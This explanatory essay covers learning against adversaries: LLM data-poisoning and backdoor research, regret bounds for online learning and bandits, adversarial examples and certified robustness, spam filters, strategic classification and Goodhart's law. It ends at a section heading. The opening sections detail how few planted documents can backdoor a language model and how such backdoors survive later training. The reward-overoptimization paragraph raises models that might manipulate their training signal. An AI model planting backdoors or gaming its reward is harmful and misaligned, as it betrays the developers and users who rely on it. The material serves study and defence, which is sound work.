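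Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set, intended to make the model produce gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

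At every model size, attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed and attacks with 250 succeeded. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The same pattern held in *fine-tuning*, a later stage in which developers train a model further on a smaller set of examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

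The number of bad examples can matter more than their share of the data, because the clean data may contain nothing about the planted case. In an average, every genuine reading pulls the result back towards the truth. But if a phrase occurs only in planted documents, everything the model learns about that phrase comes from the opponent, however much clean text is added.

This is consistent with Kearns and Li's theorem, which concerns error on cases that arise naturally. A planted response to a phrase that almost nobody uses hardly affects that error, but the opponent can trigger the response by supplying the phrase herself. The methods of 2016 protect an average, and a few hundred documents may not move any average enough to be noticed.

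The share of bad data still matters for a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the training text at random and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew as a power of ε, with an exponent that was not a whole number. In a smooth model the exponent should be 2, because a small ε moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and the clean model starts at a minimum of the loss. Cutting the corrupted share tenfold would then cut the damage 100-fold.

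Halder and colleagues show that clipping can produce such exponents when genuine data include rare extreme values. Lowering the clipping level keeps out more of the corruption but discards more true information. In one version of their model, genuine values larger than u occur at a rate proportional to 1/u³, and the damage grows as the corrupted share ε to the power 4/3, so cutting that share tenfold cuts the damage only about 22-fold. They present the link between this model and real language models as a hypothesis.

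Later experiments support the view that the number of planted examples matters, but they don't support a universal threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, with a different planted behaviour. No run with fewer than 750 planted examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) kept the number of planted examples fixed, and success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples the researchers used. A developer who tests a model's resistance with randomly selected examples can therefore badly underestimate an opponent who selects them carefully.

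The success of planting a behaviour also depends on the behaviour and the model, in ways nobody has explained. *ToxScreen* (2026) found that one kind of planted behaviour succeeded almost every time in models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, but at most 15% of the time in an 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model was the most susceptible to another kind. Anthropic cautions that the pattern in the 2025 study may not hold for larger models or for more complex and harmful behaviours.

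Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect, but they did not test whether it would survive the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that planted behaviour could survive such training, and survived more often as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Both groups put their poisoned documents directly into the training set. A real opponent would also have to get such documents through the developer's collection and filtering of web pages, an obstacle that *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines.

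Anthropic argues that the developer has an advantage because the opponent has to plant her documents before the developer inspects the data and the trained model. This makes her an oblivious adversary, unable to respond to the developer's checks. But the developer can lose this advantage by checking examples one at a time. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that planted examples that failed on their own could succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The clean examples clarified which feature should trigger the behaviour, which the planted examples alone had left ambiguous.

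## How should one predict when the sequence may be hostile?

Someone predicting a sequence that may be hostile should choose at random but favour whatever has worked best so far. Over 10,000 rounds of the coin game, a guesser who does this loses about 30 more rounds to the 70% coin than one who always calls heads. No opponent can make him do more than about 59 rounds worse, on average, than he would have done by always calling heads or always calling tails, whichever was better. The fair-coin guesser has much the same protection but loses 2,000 more rounds to the 70% coin than one who always calls heads.

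This method needs a limited list of predictions to choose from. Without one, a problem that is easy with random examples can become impossible when an opponent picks the examples.

### A pass mark that nobody can learn

Suppose an examiner passes every script above a secret pass mark between 0 and 100, and marks can have any number of decimal places. A learner sees each script's mark, predicts the decision and then hears it. If the marks are random and evenly spread, then after n scripts the pass mark lies between the highest failing mark and the lowest passing one, a gap of about 2/n of the scale. A learner who takes the middle of this gap as the pass mark gets the next script wrong with probability about 1/(2n), and makes only four or five mistakes in the first 10,000 scripts.

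A hostile examiner can make up the pass mark as she goes, as long as some pass mark would explain all her decisions. Suppose she presents a script marked 50. If the learner predicts a pass, she fails it and next presents a 75. If he predicts a fail, she passes it and next presents a 25. She can make him wrong every time by presenting the midpoint of the range still in doubt and contradicting his prediction.

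Predicting at random doesn't help him, because she can toss a fair coin for each decision, and he will then be wrong about half the time whatever he predicts. Some pass mark still fits all 10,000 decisions. She doesn't have to watch him, because she could toss the coins and write out the marks in advance.

Two numbers measure how hard a family of rules is to learn in these two situations. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. Pass marks have a VC dimension of 1. They can label one script either way, but they can't label two in all four ways, since no pass mark passes a 40 and fails a 60. Rules that pass everything between two limits can label two scripts in all four ways, but they can't pass 40 and 60 while failing 50, so their VC dimension is 2. If a family's VC dimension is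 finite, a learner with enough i.i.d. examples can get as close as he likes to its best rule.

The *Littlestone dimension*, named after the computer scientist Nick Littlestone, is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on a learner who doesn't randomise, if some rule in the family must explain all the opponent's answers. The VC dimension uses cases that are fixed before anyone labels them, but here the opponent picks each case after the previous answer. This lets her keep halving the range of possible pass marks, so pass marks have an infinite Littlestone dimension.

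The attack also needs unlimited precision. If marks had only four decimal places, there would be about a million possible pass marks. A learner who predicted whatever most of the remaining pass marks implied would rule out at least half of them with each mistake, so he could make at most 19 mistakes.

Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2018), in *Online Learning*, find that the opponent's power comes mainly from choosing the cases rather than the answers. If the cases arrive at random and the opponent chooses only the answers, the learner's regret is at most a constant factor larger than if the answers were coin flips.

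### Following the leader

Even with only two predictions to choose from, a sensible rule can fail. One such rule for the coin game is to call whichever side has come up more often so far, and heads in a tie. *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026) calls this strategy "follow the leader" and shows that its regret does not grow with the length of the game if the data are i.i.d. and the guesser sees how every option did. Against the 70% coin, it makes on average less than one more wrong call than always calling heads, however long the game lasts.

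Now suppose the coin shows tails, heads, tails, heads and so on. The guesser calls heads in the first round because of the tie, and loses. Tails is then ahead, so he calls tails and loses, which restores the tie. He is wrong in all 10,000 rounds, while always calling heads or always calling tails would have been wrong in only 5,000. If he broke ties at random, he would still be wrong in about 7,500.

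If a guesser doesn't randomise, an opponent who knows his rule can make him wrong in every round. Over 10,000 rounds, the better of the two fixed calls would have been right at least 5,000 times, so the guesser's regret (how many more mistakes he made than that fixed call) is at least 5,000.

### Exponential weights

In the early 1990s, Vladimir Vovk, and Littlestone with Manfred Warmuth, developed a method that follows the leader only gradually. In the coin game it works as follows:

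1. For each call a, count L(a), the number of rounds that call would have lost so far.
2. Give the call a weight of exp(−ηL(a)), where η is a small positive number.
3. Make each call with a probability equal to its share of the total weight, using a fresh random draw.
4. When the coin is revealed, update the counts for both calls, including the one not made.

With two possible calls and 10,000 rounds, the best η is about 0.0235. The guesser then calls a side 56% of the time when it is 10 wins ahead, 76% when it is 50 ahead and 91% when it is 100 ahead.

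The guarantee comes from tracking the total weight of all K options. It starts at K. In each round it shrinks by a factor of at most exp(−ηp + η²/8), where p is the player's expected loss in that round. If his expected losses over T rounds add up to A, the total weight at the end is at most K exp(−ηA + η²T/8). It is also at least exp(−ηB), the weight of the best fixed option, which has lost B. Putting the two together gives

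A − B ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

The best η makes the two terms equal, and the bound is then √(T ln K / 2). With two calls and 10,000 rounds, each term is 29.4, so the expected regret is at most about 59.

Each term corresponds to a kind of sequence that hurts the guesser. If the coin shows heads every time, he makes about 29 wrong calls before he settles on heads. If it alternates, he keeps leaning slightly towards the side that is about to lose, and over the whole game he makes about 29 more wrong calls than a fixed call would. An opponent who alternates for most of the game and then keeps to one side for the last few hundred rounds can make him lose about 58 more rounds than the better fixed call. Raising η makes him settle after fewer wrong calls but also makes his guesses easier for an opponent to sway, and a very large η amounts to following the leader.

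| Rule | Wrong calls in 10,000 against the 70% coin | Against an alternating coin | Against an opponent who knows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Follow the leader | 3,001 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fair coin | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Exponential weights | 3,030 | 5,029 | 5,029 |

No rule can do much better than a regret of 59. Against a fair coin, every guesser is wrong about 5,000 times on average, but always calling the side that comes up more often is wrong only about 4,960 times, so chance alone causes a regret of about 40. Seldin shows more generally that as the numbers of options and rounds grow, fair coin flips alone force a regret of √(T ln K / 2), the same as the upper bound.

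The method also works with many options, since the bound depends on the logarithm of K. With a million advisers, the bound is about 263 over 10,000 rounds. A guesser who doesn't know how long the game will last can reduce η as it goes on, which raises the bound for two calls from 59 to about 83.

The guarantee also holds against an adaptive adversary. The guesser's probabilities depend only on how the coin has fallen, so the adversary learns nothing new from seeing his calls. Rakhlin and colleagues prove that, more generally, an adversary facing the best possible player can do as well with an oblivious strategy as with an adaptive one.

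A player who can divide his stake does not need to randomise. An investor can put 56% of his money in one stock and 44% in another instead of picking one at random with those probabilities, and his loss will equal the average loss from the random choice.

### When only one result is visible

A doctor who gives a patient one treatment doesn't find out how another would have worked. Learning theorists call such problems *bandits*, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", because a gambler likewise sees only the payout from the machine he plays. He sometimes has to play machines that look worse, in case he has misjudged them.

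Suppose two machines pay 1 unit with fixed probabilities of 60% and 40%. A rule called UCB1 is designed for this case. In one version that Seldin gives, the gambler plays the machine with the highest value of

average payout so far + √(ln t / N),

where t is the number of the round and N is how often he has played that machine. The added term is large for a machine he has rarely tried, so he goes back to it until the evidence against it is strong. To tell apart two machines whose payouts differ by Δ, he needs a number of trials proportional to (ln T)/Δ². Each trial of the worse machine costs him Δ, so his regret grows in proportion to (ln T)/Δ.

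UCB1 has no random element, so whoever sets the payouts can exploit it. Suppose the gambler plays machine A whenever machines A and B are tied. A hostile owner can make A pay only in even rounds and B only in odd ones. The gambler plays A, then B, and neither pays. The machines are tied again, so he keeps alternating. After 10,000 rounds he has won nothing, although either machine would have paid 5,000 times if he had played it every round. Seldin notes that UCB1 is still fairly robust unless someone designs the sequence with knowledge of the rule.

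A different rule, EXP3, applies exponential weights to bandits. The gambler doesn't know what the other machine would have paid, so he divides each loss he sees by the probability with which he chose that machine, and records a loss of zero for the other. If he plays a machine one time in ten, a loss on it counts as ten losses. This makes the record right on average, because the nine rounds in which he doesn't play the machine count as zero. The owner can't hide payouts from him, because he may play either machine in any round and she doesn't know which he will choose.

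For K machines, EXP3's expected regret is at most √(2KT ln K), whatever payouts the owner fixes in advance. The table compares this bound with UCB1's guarantee for two machines whose fixed probabilities differ by 0.2.

| Rounds | Maximum expected regret, UCB1 with fixed probabilities | Maximum expected regret, EXP3 with any payouts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 188 | 167 |
| 1 million | 282 | 1,665 |
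| 100 million | 376 | 16,651 |

Random noise also contributes to the square-root growth in regret. After 5,000 plays on each of two machines, chance typically makes their average payouts differ by about 0.01. A gambler with 10,000 rounds can't reliably find the better machine if the true difference is 0.01, and guessing wrong could reduce his total payout by up to 100. With a million rounds, the same problem arises at a difference of about 0.001, and the possible loss rises to 1,000. UCB1's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds if the difference stays fixed, but an opponent can choose a smaller difference for a longer game.

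EXP3 guarantees low regret on average over the gambler's random draws. *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* (Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2022) points out that a single run can still, with constant probability, have regret proportional to the number of rounds. Since the average stays low, other runs must do much better than the best fixed machine. A gambler who gets only one run may prefer a rule whose guarantee holds with high probability, and Foster and colleagues construct one that also works against adaptive adversaries.

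### Opponents with limits

Most real data is neither i.i.d. nor completely arbitrary. A small investor has no opponent in the stock market, but Seldin points out that prices don't follow a fixed pattern either, because other investors would exploit it until it disappeared. Rakhlin and colleagues study *constrained adversaries*, opponents whose moves must obey restrictions, such as a limit on the total distance between successive moves. An enemy pilot who wants to mislead the gunners is similarly constrained, because he can turn only so sharply.

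A *smoothed adversary* chooses each case freely, but random noise then shifts it slightly. The noise is enough to defeat the hostile examiner. Suppose she picks the marks, but each one then moves by a random amount within a band one mark wide. The learner can divide the scale into a trillion steps, treat each step as a possible pass mark and use exponential weights to choose among them. The chance that at least two of 10,000 scripts land in the same step is only about 0.5%. If none do, the best pass mark on his list makes at most one more mistake than the best possible pass mark. His expected regret is at most about 370, compared with 5,000 without the noise.

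Very little noise is needed. If the band were 10,000 times narrower, he could use steps 10,000 times smaller, and the bound would rise only to about 430. Rakhlin and colleagues conclude that the Littlestone dimension may be too pessimistic in practice, where some noise is unavoidable. But the noise must be outside the opponent's control, because an examiner who could enter the marks herself, to as many decimal places as she liked, would still win.

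An opponent may be able to corrupt only part of the sequence. Suppose a saboteur can change the results of 100 throws of the 70% coin. If the guesser follows the leader, she can make the results alternate by changing about one throw in every two. The guesser is then wrong about 200 times in a row. Always calling heads would have been wrong in half of those rounds, so his regret is about 100. Exponential weights would have limited his regret to 59, but it would have been about 30 even without a saboteur. If he expects fewer than about 30 alterations, he should follow the leader.

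### One rule for both worlds

In 2012, Sébastien Bubeck and Aleksandrs Slivkins sought a single bandit algorithm whose regret would grow with log T if the probabilities are fixed and with √T if an opponent sets the payouts, without knowing in advance which is true. Their method starts by assuming fixed probabilities and tests this by comparing two estimates of what each machine would have paid in total. One uses the plain average payout, which is accurate for fixed probabilities but easy for an opponent to distort. The other divides each payout by the probability of playing that machine, as EXP3 does, which makes it noisier but right on average in either case. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the payouts are not following fixed probabilities, and the algorithm switches to a defensive rule.

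Julian Zimmert and Seldin later showed that an algorithm called Tsallis-INF needs no such test. It replaces the exponential weights with ones that decline more slowly as a machine falls behind. If a machine is worse than the best one by Δ in every round, the algorithm plays it in round t with a probability of roughly 1/(Δ²t). Over T rounds, that makes about (ln T)/Δ² plays, each adding Δ to the regret, so the regret is about (ln T)/Δ, the same rate as UCB1's. Against an oblivious adversary, the regret is at most proportional to √(KT), which is the best possible rate and slightly better than EXP3's.

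A method that handles both random and hostile sequences gives up more performance if the aim is to name the best option at the end. *Best of both worlds* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agency that monitors one target each week and decides at the end of the year which to investigate thoroughly. The work first appeared in 2018, and the April 2026 version adds computer-checked proofs of the main results.

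If the targets' behaviour is random with fixed averages, the agency should soon stop watching the quiet ones and concentrate on the rest. But a target who could predict when the agency was watching would behave well then. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that an agency can hardly improve on choosing a target uniformly at random every week when it faces an opponent.

They prove that, in general, no rule can be optimal in both cases. Their argument compares two possible worlds. In the first, target X is the most active on average all year. In the second, X keeps its activity low for a period early in the year, just long enough for another target to have the highest total. An agency that is efficient in the first world will have watched X too rarely during that period to tell the two worlds apart. If it names X very reliably in the first world, it will be wrong at least one time in 16 in some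 version of the second.

The price depends on how the options compare. With a gap of Δ₍ₖ₎ between the best option and the k-th best, and Δ₍₁₎ equal to the smallest gap, the number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to

- the largest value of k/Δ₍ₖ₎² if the averages are fixed and the learner can rely on it
- 1/Δ₍₁₎ times the largest value of k/Δ₍ₖ₎ if the learner must also withstand an adversary
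- K/Δ₍₁₎² if the learner always chooses uniformly.

The table applies these formulas to 200 options whose averages really are fixed, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Gaps behind the best option | Rule that relies on fixed averages | Best rule that is also safe | Uniform choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Growing as the square root of rank | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Growing in proportion to rank | 1 | 1 | 100 |

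In the first row, guarding against a hostile sequence does not hurt the learner's performance, because every option needs equal attention anyway. In the last row it hurts very little, because the learner can identify most bad options almost at once. It hurts more in the middle row, where the learner needs a good deal of time to find out which options to neglect and meanwhile has too little information about the best ones.

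Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give a simple rule that comes within logarithmic factors of these limits in many cases, including all three rows. In each round, the learner ranks the options by their estimated totals and picks one at random, with the second half as likely as the first, the third a third as likely, and so on. With 200 options, the learner picks the leader 17% of the time. The learner picks the last-placed option about a sixth as often as under uniform choice, so no option can change unobserved for long.

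### When hostility costs little

Abernethy and colleagues quote Vovk's observation that for some important problems the bounds for a hostile sequence are "only a tiny amount worse" than the average-case bounds for a random one.

Hodges and Lehmann's forecasting game, in which the fine is the squared distance between the number named and the result (1 for heads, 0 for tails), is a good example. Suppose the guesser starts at one half and afterwards names the share of heads so far. This is again following the leader, since that share is the number that would have cost him least up to then. In round t it adds only d²/t to his regret, where d is the distance between his forecast and the result. Over 10,000 rounds, the total can't exceed

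1/4 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000,

or about 9, whatever the opponent does. Against the 70% coin it averages about 2.3. The same strategy had a regret of 5,000 when he had to call heads or tails, because a single throw could reverse his call. Here, the 1,000th throw moves his forecast by at most 0.001.

Foster and colleagues identify a more general condition for decision problems, including bandits. An opponent can always pick at random, in each round, from several possible worlds. If the resulting mixture behaves like a single world that the learner already had to be ready for, the opponent's freedom to switch makes the problem little harder. This condition holds for ordinary bandits, because mixing two sets of payouts gives a third, but not for problems in which each action changes the situation the learner faces next.

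Suppose a visitor walks through 20 rooms every day, and each room has two doors. The same sequence of 20 doors wins a prize every day, and one wrong choice loses it. Each room shows him a red or blue light when he enters. One colour means that all his choices so far were right and the other that they were not, but he doesn't know which is which, and the meanings can differ between rooms. If the meanings never change, he can learn where every door leads in at most 80 days by trying one new combination of room, light and door each day. If an opponent instead resets the meanings each morning by tossing a coin for every room, he learns nothing from the lights. He then has to search through 1,048,576 sequences of doors, learning only whether each one wins the prize, which would take about half a million days on average.

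## Why do classifiers that withstand noise fail against attack?

A classifier that withstands noise can fail against attack because an attacker can put her whole change to an image into the direction that most affects the classifier's output. Random noise is spread over thousands of directions, most of which hardly affect it. To fool a simple classifier of colour photographs, an attacker needs a change nearly 400 times smaller than the random noise that would fool it. People who want a rule to favour them, such as spammers and college applicants, can exploit it in a similar way.

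Here the opponent alters only the input to a classifier that is already trained, whereas an opponent who plants training data interferes before training is finished.

### One direction among 150,528

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a brightness for red, green and blue. The simplest classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the image "cat" if the total is above a threshold and "dog" if it is below.

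Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's 150,528 brightness values by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds the results. A change of one step out of 255 in each value is too small to see. An attacker who knows the weights can raise the values with positive weights and lower the others, so that every change moves the total in the same direction, by 150,528 in all. If coin flips decide the directions instead, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by only about the square root of the number of values, or 388.

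For any weights, random noise has to be about √d times as long as the attacker's change to carry an image over the threshold, where d is the number of inputs. Let r be the length of a change (the square root of the sum of its squares) and ‖w‖ the length of the list of weights. The change moves the total by r‖w‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two lists. The attacker makes cos θ equal to 1, so the total moves by r‖w‖. For a random change, the squared cosines of its angles with d perpendicular directions add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the typical movement is r‖w‖/√d. With three inputs, noise would have to be only about 1.7 times as long as the attacker's change.

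Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, worked out this relation for linear classifiers like the one above. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to classifiers with curved boundaries between classes, such as neural networks. They measured a boundary's flatness by the largest ball that can touch it at every point, from either side, without crossing it. The √d rule still holds, up to a constant factor, if this ball is large enough compared with the image's distance from the boundary.

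They also considered an attacker who can combine only m directions picked at random. She needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. When m is 1% of d, the change must be about ten times as long, which may still be invisible. In tests on four image networks, with m as low as 1% of d, the average length needed was within 10% of this prediction. In one demonstration, they made a network label a photograph "pineapple" by adding imperceptible copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016".

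The evidence is weaker for purely random noise, where m is 1. For a 224-by-224 image, the theorem then requires a ball whose radius is at least 750,000 times the image's distance from the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues report only that slices through a boundary looked flat enough when m was about a thousandth of d.

### Errors that noise seldom finds

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that noise and attackers exploit the same errors. Around any image there are altered versions that the classifier gets wrong. Noise occasionally lands on one by chance, while an attacker looks for the nearest. For a linear classifier, the error rate μ in noise determines how far away the nearest one is:

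distance = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each number, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations.

Suppose a small image consists of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1, and a classifier gets 1% of the image's noisy copies wrong when σ is 0.1. A typical noisy copy is at a distance of 5.54 from the original, but the nearest error is only 0.23 from it.

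Reducing the error rate in noise moves the nearest error only slightly farther away. For the nearest error to be at a distance of 0.5, the classifier would have to misclassify only about one noisy copy in 3.5 million. A test on 10,000 copies would then almost certainly find no errors, yet an attacker could cause one with a change less than a tenth as long as typical noise.

Ford and colleagues found that real networks come close to this formula. For most test images, an attack found an error at roughly the distance predicted from the network's error rate in noise. Training a network against attacks also made it better at handling noise, and training on noise gave it some resistance to attack. Several published defences that later attacks broke had not improved performance in noise either, so a simple noise test would have cast doubt on them from the start.

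Part of the connection has been proved mathematically. For any classifier, at least half of the noisy copies of an image are no further from an error than the distance given by the formula, though the original image could be further away. One network for reading handwritten digits did not fit the general pattern. Training against attacks had made it resist small, deliberately chosen changes, but in strong noise it read only 78% of digits correctly, compared with 97% for an ordinary network.

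Resistance to attack doesn't protect against every natural change either. When Ford and colleagues severely reduced the contrast of small photographs, an ordinary network still classified 86% of them correctly, while one trained against attacks classified only 55% correctly.

### Using noise as a defence

A defender can use the same formula to guarantee that small attacks will fail. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed a method that makes many noisy copies of an image, classifies each one and gives the most common answer. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the classifier calls at least 90% of the copies "cat". Then no change to the image shorter than

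σ Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64

can alter the answer.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image. The attacker's change shifts the whole cloud, and she wants more than half of it to land where the classifier is wrong. At most 10% of the cloud starts there. In the worst case for the defender, all the errors lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, 1.28 standard deviations from the cloud's centre. After a shift of length s, the share of copies called "cat" is then Φ(1.28 − s/0.5), where Φ is the bell curve's cumulative probability. This share stays above one half until s reaches 0.64. Any other arrangement of the errors would require a larger shift, so the defender can rely on this limit without knowing how the network works.

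Cohen and colleagues also proved that the 90% figure alone can't justify a larger radius. They tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and chose the best noise level for each length of change.

| Length of the attacker's change | Guaranteed correct | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% |
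| 3 | 12% | 44% |

More noise protects against larger changes, but it also hides details that the classifier needs, so the protection covers only small changes. A change of length 1 could alter 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255. An attacker who may alter all 150,528 numbers in an image by up to 4 steps, a common limit in tests, can make a change of length 6.

The defender also has to estimate, by sampling, what share of noisy copies get the same answer. To be 99.9% sure of each guarantee, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the guaranteed radius is just under four times the noise level. The defender must draw new noise each time, because an attacker who knew the draws in advance could look for a change that fools that sample.

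If the vote is too close, the method gives no answer. An attacker can cause this by altering the image to bring the vote close to a tie, much as a jammer can stop communication by making the receiver reject every transmission.

### Attacks that a test leaves out

Most defences come without a guarantee, so researchers test them by attacking them. A common attack, projected gradient descent, calculates which tiny change to each number in the input would do most to cause an error, makes that change and repeats the process, keeping the total change within a limit. If this attack fails, another might still succeed, so the accuracy researchers measure is an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy against the best attack.

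Some defences block the attacker's search for errors without removing the errors. For example, a defence might round every brightness to one of a few levels. Tiny changes then usually have no effect on the output, so they don't show the attacker which direction to search in. An attacker who knows about the rounding can plan her change on a copy of the classifier that doesn't round, then check that it works on the real one.

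A designer can end up with such a defence without meaning to. If he tries 20 versions and keeps the one that does best against a fixed set of attacks, he will tend to pick one that happens to confuse those attacks, but a real attacker can choose her method after seeing his defence.

Defended image classifiers still make many more errors under attack, and how many depends on the attack used. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports tests of 17 defended ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 photographs, with each colour value changed by up to 4 steps out of 255. A mid-ranking classifier was right on 75.0% of the unaltered images, 56.1% after 100 steps of projected gradient descent and 53.6% under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. Another fell from 48.4% under the first attack to 42.4% under the second, while a third fell only from 46.0% to 43.1%.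 Ranking these last two by the weaker attack therefore puts them in the wrong order for those images.

### Spammers and their filter

A spammer can add words to a message, though she can't change them by invisible amounts. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) studied a filter that scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in ordinary mail, and blocks a message if the total is too high. Because this classifier is linear, a spammer can pick the words that lower the total most.

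They tested the filter on 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. It missed 94 of the spam messages as originally written. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each, the filter missed all 481.

A filter designed with the spammer in mind missed only 93 spam messages and blocked no genuine mail. For each message it receives, it works out which spam messages the spammer would have disguised as that one, and adds up their probabilities. A message with a string of unusually innocent words is unlikely to be ordinary spam, but it is what someone trying to beat the original filter would send. When the spammer could replace words with synonyms instead, the original filter missed 408 messages and the new one missed 164.

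The new filter relies on knowing what the spammer gives up by changing a message and which filter she is trying to beat. When Dalvi and colleagues let both the filter and the spammer keep adapting, the two sides never reached a stable state. Once the spammer used innocent words, the filter treated them as signs of spam. She then dropped them, the filter treated them as innocent again, and she went back to using them.

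Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods for data that change over time don't solve this problem, because they don't account for changes that depend on the classifier. The guesser who followed the last 50 throws of a worn coin had the same weakness.

### Unread books

People can also change their behaviour to suit a rule without being hostile to whoever made it. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) describe a school that learns that children from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school admits children based on the number of books at home, parents can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

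They model this as a game in which the school publishes its rule first and applicants then decide whether to change their details, at a cost. The school wants to judge applicants correctly by their original details. Unlike spammers and the people who filter spam, the school and its applicants often want the same thing, since both gain when a good student gets in.

Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and any family will buy up to 40 more to get a place. If the school asks for 100, families with 60 to 99 will buy enough to qualify. If it asks for 140, only families that started with at least 100 will qualify, so the school gets exactly the children it wanted. But families that started with 100 to 139 books now have to buy more, even though they already had as many as the school wanted.

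The solution also depends on families being alike. If some would buy 80 books and others none, a threshold of 140 lets in a family that has 60 books and buys 80 more, but turns away one that has 130 and buys none. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on fake reviews from a Brazilian social network. With inaccurate estimates of the costs, it still beat a standard classifier when there was even a small amount of gaming.

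A school could instead keep its rule secret. Hardt and colleagues consider this unreliable, because the rule may leak and applicants can often work it out from who gets in.

The school also can't find the right threshold by looking back at its records. If it asked for 100 books last year, the families who bought their way in will all have exactly 100. Had it asked for 101, they would have bought one more, even though the records make it look as if 101 would have kept them out and lost hardly any good students. Ordinary regret, the measure used for prediction methods that favour whatever has worked best, ignores this response. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) proposes *Stackelberg regret*, which compares the school's results with those of the best fixed rule after allowing for how applicants would have responded to that rule. Chen, Liu and Podimata proved in *Learning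 Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (2019) that, in some cases, any method that makes average regret vanish by one of these measures leaves it large by the other.

### Goodhart's law

The school's problem is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this can happen. With books as the measure and a child's ability as the goal, they are:

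- **Regressional:** the homes with the most books include some where the number overstates the child's ability by chance.
- **Extremal:** the usual link breaks down at very high values, because a home with 20,000 books may belong to a bookseller.
- **Causal:** the school sends books to every home, which raises the count without making the children more able.
- **Adversarial:** parents buy books in order to get a place.

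*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional form as the easiest to overcome, because Bayes' theorem can correct for it. Suppose 10,000 people take a test, and each score is the sum of ability and luck, which are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The top 100 score about 3.8 above average, but half of that is luck, so their ability is about 1.9 above average. An employer who halves each score's distance from the average will have accurate expectations of ability, and the top scorers are still the best people to hire.

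Now suppose 100 people of average ability buy the answers and score 5 above average. They are only 1% of the candidates, but choosing the 100 highest scores selects almost all of them. The employer's correction predicts that this group's ability is 2.5 above average, when the true figure is close to zero.

The difference between noise and deliberate deception also limits forecasts about AI systems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens when developers train a language model too hard on an imperfect substitute for human judgement. The models of the time couldn't deliberately manipulate the substitute, and the paper warns that its formulas may fail for models that can.

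*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online critique of the four categories, objects that the adversarial category is too broad, and that it refers to agents while the others are mostly statistical. Extreme luck can do as much damage as cheating. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that selecting high scores does little harm if errors in the measure follow a bell curve, but that the highest scores can go with worse results if very large errors are common enough. A marking mistake that gave 100 random candidates a score of 5 would ruin the employer's choice as thoroughly as the cheats did. He could correct for the mistake by giving the top scorers a second test, but the cheats would buy the answers to that test too.

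## How does a controller cope with hostile disturbances and lying sensors?

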